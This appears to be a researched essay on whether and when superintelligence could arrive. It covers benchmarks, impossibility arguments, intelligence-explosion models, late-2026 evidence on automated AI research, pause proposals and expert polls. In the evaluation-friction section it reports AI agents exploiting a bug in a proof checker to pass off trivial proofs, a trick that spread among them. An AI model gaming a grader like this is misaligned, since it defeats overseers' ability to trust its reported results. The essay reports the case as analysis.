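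A highly specialised model may score low on the index despite being excellent in its own field, and developers can inflate a model's score by tuning it to particular benchmarks. A high score also doesn't guarantee competence at a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard for an employee.

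### Easy questions and uneven abilities

AI systems can be far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, an unevenness known as jaggedness. The commentator Ethan Mollick called the model Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", according to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) looked for the low points in models' abilities, whereas most benchmarks measure the high points.

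Kelly and colleagues' test has 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. One question is how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. During the test's development, at least one AI model had answered each question wrongly, and at least three of four people had solved the original in each family. The researchers then gave each question to 18 models, six times per model. They calculated how often a model would answer a question correctly on a single try, and how often it would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers.

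| Model | Single try | All sixteen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6 Astra by five points on Epoch AI's index but trails it by almost ten percentage points on consistent success here. As in the toy example, which system ranks higher depends on which tasks count.

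A model's chance of answering correctly on all sixteen tries depends on how its errors are distributed as well as how many it makes. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread at random, its 97.8% success rate would give it only about a 70% chance of sixteen correct answers. It does much better because most of its errors are on a few questions that it almost always gets wrong. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall comes from questions a model never gets right and half from questions it gets right only some of the time. Visual mistakes, such as misjudging a position or miscounting objects, account for 73% of wrong answers.

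The exam does not show that people are more reliable. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, slightly below the single-try scores of the best twelve models on the full exam. All four people answered correctly on only 86 of the 136 originals. Nobody tested one person repeatedly on the same family, so there is no human figure to compare with Astra's 92.4%.

People and models found different parts of the exam hard. On the larger pool of 315 candidate questions, people did worst on mathematical and rule-following tasks (76%) and best on visual ones (84%). The models, tested only on the original questions that were kept after selection, did best on mathematical tasks (98%) and worst on visual ones (83%). Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. The questions are not a fair sample of human tasks, because the researchers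 wrote them to make models fail. Still, the result is a reason not to use a scale that ranks models against one another to measure how far a model is above or below people.

### Whether a system could lead on everything

Some critics conclude that "more intelligent than people" has no clear meaning. The technology writer Kevin Kelly and the AI researcher François Chollet have both argued against treating intelligence as a single quantity that a machine could have more of. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft book chapter, makes a similar case using animals. Caterpillars, bats and chimpanzees have very different mental abilities, suited to how each species lives. Extra ability can be a disadvantage if it uses more energy, or if it produces more information than an animal can sort through in time.

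This is a good objection to reading too much into a total score, but it doesn't rule out superintelligence, because a system could be ahead on every dimension. If one student beats another in every school subject, nobody has to decide whether physics matters more than French. According to the draft chapter, such a system is logically possible but unlikely to arrive soon enough, or work fast enough, to help with urgent problems such as climate change.

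However, Leike and Hutter proved that no agent can do at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some. Wherever two agents would choose differently, there is a possible environment that rewards one choice forever and punishes the other forever. Most such environments are unrelated to anything people care about, and definitions of superintelligence usually refer to human tasks. A system can lead on every task in a limited list, and it then ranks first however the tasks are weighted.

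The models of 2026 have no such lead, so their ranking still depends on how much weight each ability is given. The dispensability argument doesn't need an overall ranking, because it depends on particular abilities, such as keeping power stations and chip factories running. A system could have those abilities and still miscount mugs. A system could also have a very high total score and still need people for one ability it lacked.

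### What no intellect could do

Even a system that was best at every human task would face physical limits, and Genewein and colleagues list several. No signal travels faster than light, which takes about an eighth of a second to go round the Earth, so a system spread across the planet could not act on all its information at once. Erasing information requires a minimum amount of energy, and a finite space with finite energy can hold only so much information.

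There are also mathematical limits. No program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Other problems are solvable in principle but may take too long. For example, 30 towns can be visited in about 2.7 × 10³² different orders, far too many to check one by one. But such limits often apply to the worst case or the exact answer, and a good approximate method can find a short route without checking them all.

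Lack of data is harder to overcome. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. A player who says yes gets the note. After a dozen rounds, any intelligent player would say yes every time, but the questioner plans to shoot anyone who says yes in the thirteenth. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. However intelligent the players were, they couldn't discover the plan without some evidence of it.

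Gathering more evidence often takes time, because weather, living bodies and economies are hard to simulate precisely and some experiments have to run in real time. A superintelligence might design a better drug in an afternoon, but if only a trial could show how patients fare after five years, it would still have to wait five years. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell from these limits whether a superintelligence could achieve feats such as curing ageing or simulating a whole human brain.

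## Why superintelligence might never arrive, and the replies

People who say that superintelligence will never exist can mean one of four things. Some think that no computer could be superintelligent, however large or well designed. Others think that the concept is confused, or that a very intelligent machine would have much less power than the word suggests. Some expect progress to stall first, and some expect humanity to decide against building it. These claims need different evidence. For example, a proof about the limits of computation would not show whether humanity will decide against building superintelligence. A survey respondent who ticks "never" could hold any of the four views.

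### Whether a computer could do it at all

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known early case against thinking machines, in a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation and then in his book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). AI programs of the time mostly followed rules that programmers had written down, and Dreyfus argued that human skill doesn't work that way. An experienced driver doesn't consult a list of facts about children to notice that a child on the pavement is about to run into the road. A programmer who tried to write such a list would also need rules about when each fact matters, then rules for applying those rules, and so on without end. Dreyfus thought people don't need such rules because their bodies, needs and shared way of life make some things stand out as important.

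Dreyfus was largely right about rule-following programs, and most engineers gave up trying to write out common sense by hand. His argument is weaker against neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting many numerical connections. In the 1992 edition of his book, he argued that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared human needs and had something like a human body. Today's language models have neither, yet text alone has given them a great deal of human judgement about what is relevant. Their trouble judging positions and counting objects in pictures may still be a sign that text leaves something out.

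In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith made the stronger claim that a machine equal to human intelligence is mathematically impossible. They argue that human intelligence is an ability of a complex system, the brain and nervous system, and that nobody can model such a system well enough to run it on a computer. The parts of a complex system keep changing how they interact, its behaviour depends on context, and it never settles into a stable statistical pattern. A learning program needs past examples that resemble the future, but human conversation, for instance, keeps producing situations unlike any on record.

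The conclusion could be false even if both premises are true. Copying a particular brain would require a faithful model of it, but a superintelligence only has to do cognitive work better than people do. A calculator, for example, does arithmetic without a model of the brain. Landgrebe and Smith accept that machines can surpass people at narrow tasks, so their argument needs a further premise, that general ability is out of reach without a model of the brain. Their critics deny this premise. Landgrebe and Smith also argued that machines would not master human language. That claim looks much weaker now than it did in 2022, though a defender could say that fluent conversation falls short of mastery.

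In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues (2024) imagined an engineer who can draw examples of how people behave in different situations. The engineer must find a program of limited length that picks a suitable behaviour noticeably more often than random guessing would. They offered a proof that this problem is NP-hard, which means a fast general method for solving it would also give fast methods for a huge family of problems that most computer scientists believe have none. They concluded that any systems companies produce in the near future are at best "decoys".

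Michael Guerzhoy's reply, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), argues that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the examples a system learns from. The proof shows that no fast method works for every possible pattern of behaviour, including patterns as scrambled as a good cipher, but human behaviour is one particular, highly regular pattern. Repairing the proof would require defining "human-like" precisely enough to show that human behaviour is among the hard cases, and allowing for the built-in leanings that make a given learning system better at some patterns than others. Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands. The proof also sets the engineer a very low target, which is to beat random guessing. Language models do this whenever they finish a sentence sensibly, which would be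 surprising if human behaviour really were one of the hard cases.

Arguments of this kind are also limited to digital computers, or even to programs that learn from data. The brain is a physical object, and evolution produced it without anyone solving van Rooij's problem. Genewein and colleagues mention analogue computing and chips that imitate nerve cells as possible later directions for AI, so a proof about one kind of machine might not apply to later ones.

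### Whether power follows from intelligence

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then both at Princeton, published *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. They share the doubts about a single scale of intelligence, but their main argument is about power, by which they mean the ability to change one's surroundings. In their view, people are powerful because of their technology, not because of their brains, which have changed little in thousands of years. People will also have AI among their tools, so comparing a machine with an unaided person is misleading.

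Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in the same sense as electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades to do it. Researchers must invent a method, companies must turn it into products, and then other organisations must change how they work. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings around the motors. Hospitals, banks and power companies have good reasons to be slow to hand over important decisions, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI. They describe the coming decades and don't try to prove that no machine could ever outthink everybody.

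The argument from slow adoption is weakest inside AI companies, which can use a better system in their own research almost immediately. At Anthropic, the AI-written share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Hospitals may take decades to adopt a technology, but their delay does not limit how capable it becomes in the meantime.

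Narayanan and Kapoor have since conceded something close to this. In November 2025 they published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and other forecasters who expected superintelligence soon. The two sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" existed, and that strong AGI would not be normal if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. They therefore disagree mostly about whether and when such a system will arrive. Kapoor still had doubts a year later, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

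In *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, the writer Magnus Vinding objects to the idea that superintelligence would be to people what people are to chimpanzees, a comparison that often makes it seem overwhelming. He argues that the biggest difference between the two species is that people have symbolic language and physics and chimpanzees have neither, and that a machine could improve on human physics but could not repeat the step from having none to having some. He cites the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks people can already understand a good deal about minds more capable than their own, whereas a goldfish has no abstract understanding.

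This is a fair warning against assuming that a superintelligence would be incomprehensible. But a system could greatly outperform people by working faster and running as many copies. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10¹³ tokens, or short pieces of text, a day. A model uses roughly 500,000 tokens to do a day of a researcher's work, so the company could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Their range is 2 million to 200 million, and they assume that a system with expert ability would cost no more to run than today's systems.

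### Four routes and the computing behind them

The claim that progress will stall has to hold for every route from AGI to superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues describe four, and several could operate at once.

The most familiar route to superintelligence is scaling, or training larger models on more data with more computing power. Developers could also find new paradigms. Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that current methods are not enough even for AGI, and many researchers are trying to add abilities such as learning continuously after training. Some of the missing abilities may need only modest additions, while others could require an entirely different design, which makes new paradigms the hardest route to forecast.

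A superintelligence could also be a collective of many AGI systems organised like a company or a market. Its members could exchange information far faster than people, and an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee. It is unclear how much near-identical copies would gain from working together, because human groups benefit from members who know different things.

In recursive improvement, AI systems help develop better AI systems, which they can do by writing better code and designing better chips. They can also produce proofs, software tools and training data that later systems reuse, much as people build on books written before them. A group of systems that divides its work efficiently can use the resources it saves to grow.

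The case that these routes are open rests largely on the growth of computing. Chips provide about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year, and investment in them has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by about a factor of three. These gains multiply, so "effective compute" grows each year by a factor of

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

Genewein and colleagues round this down to 10, which would mean a 10-billion-fold increase in a decade.

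The growth in investment is the least likely to last. Ten years of 2.5-fold annual growth would multiply spending by about 9,500, and Chan and colleagues note that AI companies already spend a larger share of US output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. If spending stopped growing, growth in effective compute would drop to 4.5-fold a year, which still amounts to more than 1,800-fold in five years. But effective compute is an input, and ability may not grow as fast. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute, tenfold growth each year produces only steady progress.

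### What could slow progress down

Genewein and colleagues list seven frictions and suggest what might offset each of them.

| Friction | How it could slow progress | What could offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Good human-made training data runs out | Simulations, self-generated data, learning by trial and error |
| Resources | Money, chips and energy cannot keep growing fast enough | Income from AI, greater efficiency, new construction |
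| Limits of neural networks | Current methods never reach even AGI | Additions to the method, or a new paradigm |
| Harder research | The easy discoveries come first | Large numbers of automated researchers |
| Abstraction | Systems trained on human concepts cannot form new ones | Collectives, learning directly from the physical world |
| Evaluation | Nobody can reliably grade general ability above the human level | AI help in making and marking tests |
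| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or a public backlash lead governments to impose limits | Commercial and military competition |

Genewein and colleagues illustrate the abstraction problem by imagining a model trained on as much text as a current one, but with scientific knowledge only from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that this model could reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack calculus and any concept of gravitation or electromagnetism. But people also needed centuries of observation and experiment to get there, and a machine with instruments could carry those out too. If this friction is real, it would probably limit progress to the speed of experiments rather than end it.

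The evaluation problem may be more serious, because a system that trains on a faulty score learns to exploit the fault. Genewein and colleagues describe a group of AI agents that had to prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Several other agents reported the cheating unprompted and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no way to stop the cheats or alert the researchers.

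Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, add an eighth friction, unreliable surroundings. An AI agent that buys goods for a company might have to find suppliers, compare them, ask about changes, negotiate, pay and check the delivery. If each of these six steps succeeds 90% of the time, the whole purchase succeeds only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). This calculation leaves out retries. With one independent retry at each step, the figure rises to 94%. Ding and Wang work for Alibaba, which would benefit from their proposed remedy, more use of dependable commercial supply platforms.

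The philosopher David Thorstad combines several of these points in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously, but in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) they name Thorstad's paper and Tom Reed's *The Goodhart singularity* as the two strongest pieces against the idea. Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it.

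Thorstad disputes the claim that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate for long enough to leave people far behind. He considers it extraordinary and says it needs correspondingly strong evidence. Good ideas get harder to find as a field matures. Research is also limited by its slowest essential part. If experiments take up a tenth of the time and nobody can shorten them, making everything else instantaneous speeds research up only tenfold. Physical resources eventually run short. In fields such as chess, exponential growth in computing power has brought only about linear growth in performance.

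At least two of these points have reasonable replies. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at their historical pace takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years, but if effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many automated researchers for the same money after about 15 months. The additional researchers would speed up only the thinking, because they would still have to wait for experiments.

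In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows why the chess evidence is hard to interpret. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, which is logarithmic. Each equal gain in Elo points multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by the same factor, so progress that is linear in Elo is exponential in the odds of winning. Neither is obviously the right scale for intelligence, so the chess record can't show whether returns are diminishing.

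Vinding instead offers a historical argument from the software engineer Ramez Naam. Intel has long used computers to design faster chips, which then go into the computers that design the next ones. Despite this loop of self-improvement, the company's growth slowed as it got larger. Vinding thinks that even if a million times as many agents were working on software, shortages of hardware and energy would soon slow them down, so the real question is whether the whole economy can grow explosively. Chan and colleagues accept that earlier technologies had such loops. They think AI could differ because it would take over a growing share of the research itself, whereas Intel's computers still depended on hundreds of engineers for each design.

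### The feedback model

Chan and colleagues use a simple model to work out when such a loop speeds up and when it slows down. Let A be the quality of AI software, measured for example by how much work a fixed stock of chips can do. Suppose that machines do all AI research, so that doubling A also doubles the number of automated researchers. Then

growth rate of A = c × A^p

where c is a constant and the growth rate is proportional, like an interest rate. The exponent p equals λ − β. The number λ measures how much faster progress goes with more researchers, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

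Each time A doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^p, so the next doubling takes 2^(−p) times as long. Chan and colleagues put the current doubling time at 4.5 months. The last column below shows how long ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, would take starting from that doubling time.

| p | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
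| 0.2 | 87% | 26 months |
| 0 | 100% | 45 months |
| −0.2 | 115% | 91 months |

A small change in p makes a large difference to the speed of progress. A negative p rules out an explosion, which is what Thorstad argues against, but progress continues, and the thousandfold improvement still arrives after seven and a half years. For progress to stop permanently short of superintelligence, there must also be a ceiling below it.

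Chan and colleagues estimate p from historical data on three areas of AI research. On average λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so p is 0.39 and each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. Progress would then be ten times faster within about a year and a half. The uncertainty is large, however. In two of the three areas, the 90% range includes values at which p is negative. The data also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from hardware.

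The value of λ is also odd. Ord explains that the economic model behind the equation normally keeps λ at or below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ is 1 and the ratio of λ to β stays the same, p falls to about 0.28. An explosion still happens, but the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17.

With any positive p, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Ord doubts that anybody in the field expects this, and he shows that it depends on treating improvement as continuous. Real systems improve in rounds, and the time each round takes is called the "generation time". If that time cannot fall below some minimum, growth can still accelerate enormously but never becomes infinite. Training runs can take three months or more. With p at 0.39, the third doubling would have to take about 2.6 months, so each run would soon have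 to produce more than one doubling, or improvements would have to come without new runs.

Ord finds it plausible that growth will instead accelerate as machines replace people in the loop, continue for a while at a faster but steady rate, and then level off. The ceiling could come from the available training data, silicon chips, neural networks as a method, or intelligence itself, and these ceilings may be very far apart. Ord also points out that A in this model measures efficiency, so the model strictly describes an explosion of labour. Adding even a billion cheap researchers might not supply an ability that each of them lacks.

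### Evidence from late 2026

Reports from late 2026 mainly address whether progress is stalling. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, tracks a "time horizon", which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Testers time skilled people on mostly software tasks and give the same tasks to the models. The best time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. According to Chan and colleagues, it doubled roughly every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that continued, by mid-2028 AI systems could do tasks that take an expert several months. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America reports that they added much longer and more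 open-ended tasks, and that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

A time horizon is easy to misread. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR's human testers start a task without background knowledge, as a new employee or a freelancer would. Somebody who already knew the project could be much faster. Time estimates are least certain for the longest tasks. When METR (2026) expanded its task set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Ord adds that even an infinite time horizon would only show perfect reliability on tasks of this kind. The system might still lack creativity, or need far more examples than a person to learn something new.

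Progress has been weaker where nobody can check the answer automatically. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff judged none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is some evidence for the evaluation problem, since choosing a research direction is more like judging an argument than fixing a bug.

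The evidence from inside AI companies is similarly mixed. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. But they note that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days, and that success on benchmarks doesn't always make real work more productive. If some research tasks stay hard for machines, they could become the bottleneck that Thorstad's argument depends on.

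AI systems have also shown some research judgement. Chan and colleagues report that in some situations these systems predict more accurately than human experts which research ideas will work and which next steps are worth taking. One automated system came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference, though workshops can have laxer standards than the conference itself. Good judgement matters because a shortage of computing power for experiments could hold research back, and choosing experiments better could ease that shortage. Chan and colleagues say that the limited data available rule out a software-driven explosion if experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, but nobody yet knows whether they must.

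The most direct evidence comes from inside Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast (roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's role in the research and observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

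Together, these results make it hard to argue that progress has already stalled. They don't determine p, because spending and hardware were growing over the same period, and they don't show where a ceiling might be. They are slight evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's picture of slow adoption, but only inside AI companies. They barely affect the impossibility arguments, since Landgrebe and Smith never denied that machines could do well at particular tasks. Measurements of ability also can't predict whether governments will allow the work to continue.

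### Whether people will choose not to build it

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, as well as the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry. More than 100,000 people had signed by the end of the year. In a poll that the institute released with the statement, 64% of American adults said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed.

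No government had adopted such a prohibition by early December 2026, but people within the AI industry had begun to support proposals to control the pace of development. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Chan and colleagues' September paper, co-written by Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, among others, recommends that policymakers consider limits on how much AI capabilities may increase in a given period, and ways to verify that companies and countries comply.

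Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more detailed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He proposed that governments should be able to block risky training, and that companies should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals by members of Congress to regulate the most advanced AI, none of which had become law. Most of these ideas would delay superintelligence or make it safer to build, rather than prohibit it.

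People who doubt that humanity will abstain from building superintelligence usually point to competition. Rendall and colleagues write that many Americans believe their country is in a race with China, and quote President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A government that believes this has little reason to stop alone. Genewein and colleagues add that development could move to countries with weaker rules, and that effective global regulation has been rare. But the race is partly a matter of belief. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on reaching superintelligence first, and they think American restraint could help avoid provoking a race. States do sometimes give up a dangerous technology, as Joy's example of biological weapons shows, though those weapons never promised large profits.

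A permanent ban would also become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. In 2026 only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced models, so inspectors would have a short list of data centres to watch. If the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling fourfold or more each year, the list will grow to include universities, small companies and criminal groups. A ban would slow that fall by ending much of the research behind it, but chips would keep improving for other purposes. The Statement doesn't ask for a permanent ban, since its prohibition would end once its two conditions were met.

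## What experts say about whether and when

For more than fifty years, pollsters have asked AI researchers when machines will match human intelligence. They have rarely asked about superintelligence itself. They usually ask when machines will be able to do people's jobs, and sometimes how soon after that far better machines would appear. Only some pollsters accept "never" as an answer, and even they may leave it out of their averages.

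### The first polls

The computer scientist Donald Michie published the earliest of these polls in 1973. He had asked 67 British and American computer scientists, all working in or close to machine intelligence, how many years away "computing exhibiting intelligence at adult human level" was. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that Michie's graph shows nobody at 5 years, 1% at 10, 17% at 20, 19% at 50 and 25% at more than 50. The graph has no point for "never", and the five figures add up to only 62%. The other 38% may have thought it impossible or had no opinion. The people who chose 10 or 20 years were wrong, and those who chose 50 expected adult-level machines by about 2022.

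A 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, AI@50, marked the fiftieth anniversary of the workshop that launched the field. The audience included every living participant of the original workshop, many prominent researchers and a group of graduate students with US military funding. They voted on the earliest date at which machines would be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 who voted, 50 chose "never", 50 chose more than 50 years, and 23 expected it sooner.

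The Dartmouth poll had the highest share of "never" answers of any well-known poll, probably partly because of its wording. The phrase "every other aspect of human intelligence" could include humour, emotion and conscious experience. A superintelligence would not need any of these, so somebody could vote "never" and still expect machines to overtake people. On the same day, far fewer audience members thought that people would never understand the brain well enough to simulate human thought.

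### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), a term they coined for a machine able to do most jobs "at least as well as a typical human". Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, then give the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, or tick "never". The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

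Of the 170 people who replied, 28 ticked "never" for the 90% chance, 7 for the 50% chance and 2 for the 10% chance. Those who ticked "never" only at 90% thought that HLMI might well arrive, but that its probability would never reach 90%. The 7 people at 50% thought it would never be as likely as not. The 2 people at 10% thought the chance would always stay below 10%, and they are the poll's closest measure of how many people thought HLMI practically impossible.

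Müller and Bostrom left all these answers out of their averages. This hardly affects the 2040 date, which is missing only 7 people, but it matters more for the 2075 date, which is missing 28. If those 28 answers counted as later than any date, the median would fall about 60% of the way through the 142 dated answers instead of halfway, so it would probably be later than 2075.

When Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, 17.8% of respondents, or about 30 people, selected "No method will ever contribute to this aim". This is hard to reconcile with the fact that only 7 people thought the probability of HLMI would never reach 50%. Some respondents may have misread the option, or meant that no single method would be enough.

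The overall median also depends on who replied. The response rate was 65% among people who had attended two conferences on AGI in Oxford, 49% among those from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 29% among the 100 most cited AI authors and 10% among members of a Greek AI association. People from the AGI conferences sent 72 of the 170 replies. Their median date for even odds was 2040, while the other three groups gave 2048 or 2050. That gap of eight or ten years is small compared with the half-century between the 10% and 90% dates, but the survey's best-known number, 2040, is the date given by the group most committed to building AGI.

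### Etzioni's question about superintelligence

Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked researchers directly about superintelligence. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent his single question to 193 of its fellows, researchers honoured for long records of important work. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, gives the wording in its summary, *Etzioni 2016 survey*. Etzioni quoted Bostrom's older definition, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

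Eighty fellows answered. None chose the next 10 years, 6 chose 10 to 25 years, 54 chose more than 25 years and 20 chose "never". Etzioni reported the results in *MIT Technology Review* under the headline "Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think".

Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that experts were in fact worried. Russell, a computer scientist well known for warning about advanced AI, disclosed that he had answered the poll and chosen "more than 25 years", which put him among the 67.5% that seemed to support Etzioni's headline. A person can expect superintelligence in 2050 and still be alarmed about it, and the poll had no question about alarm. The category also groups people who expected superintelligence in 2045 with people who expected it in the year 3000. The poll does show that three-quarters of these senior researchers thought superintelligence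 would arrive eventually.

| Poll | What would "never" happen | "Never" answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI@50, 2006 | Machines simulate every aspect of human intelligence | 50 of 123 (41%) |
| AI@50, 2006 | People understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate thought | 19 of 89 (21%) |
| AI@50, 2006 | People understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate thought | 15 of 110 (14%) |
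| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | HLMI reaches a 90% chance of existing | 28 of 170 (16.5%) |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | HLMI reaches a 50% chance of existing | 7 of 170 (4.1%) |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | HLMI reaches a 10% chance of existing | 2 of 170 (1.2%) |
| Etzioni, 2016 | "We" achieve superintelligence | 20 of 80 (25%) |

The share ranges from about 1% to 41%, and much of the difference comes from the questions asked. Etzioni's wording, "we will achieve", even leaves room for a fellow who thought superintelligence was possible but expected humanity to decide against building it.

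### Thousands of AI authors

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led four much larger surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the third, which 2,778 researchers took in the autumn of 2023. All of them had published in one of six leading conferences or journals the year before. The definition of HLMI was much stricter than in the older survey, requiring that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were asked to ignore tasks for which being human is an inherent advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what was feasible, whether or not anybody adopted it.

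The combined forecast in the 2023 survey gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date had barely changed between the 2016 survey (2061) and the 2022 survey (2060), but it moved thirteen years earlier in the following year. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys.

HLMI in this sense is close to superintelligence. A machine that beats human workers at every task would reach the top level of Morris and colleagues' scale if "human workers" includes the best ones, since that level doesn't require beating people by any particular margin. Grace and colleagues did not specify which workers they meant. Their 2047 date is for a much more capable machine than Müller and Bostrom's 2040 date, which was for an HLMI that only had to match a typical person in most professions.

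### Tasks, occupations and fitted curves

Grace and colleagues also asked a smaller group of 774 respondents about "full automation of labour", when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave this a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years after the 2047 date for HLMI. The gap is very odd because occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply in 2047, they should be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply then too.

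One commentary, *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, calls 2047 rather late but reasonable and says the contrast with 2116 makes no sense. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and do not know its cause. Only the respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue undisrupted. Those asked about occupations were first asked to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a surgeon at work may make automation seem further off than reading the words "every task" does. Some respondents may also have thought about when employers would adopt the machines, despite instructions not to. The gap exceeded sixty years in all three surveys, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

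A second change of wording affected the answers. Half the respondents estimated the chance of HLMI by a given year, and the other half gave the year by which HLMI would have a given chance of arriving. The first group put a 50% chance of HLMI at 2057, and the second put it at 2040. The 2047 estimate combines the two groups with equal weight. Nobody knows which wording gives more accurate forecasts.

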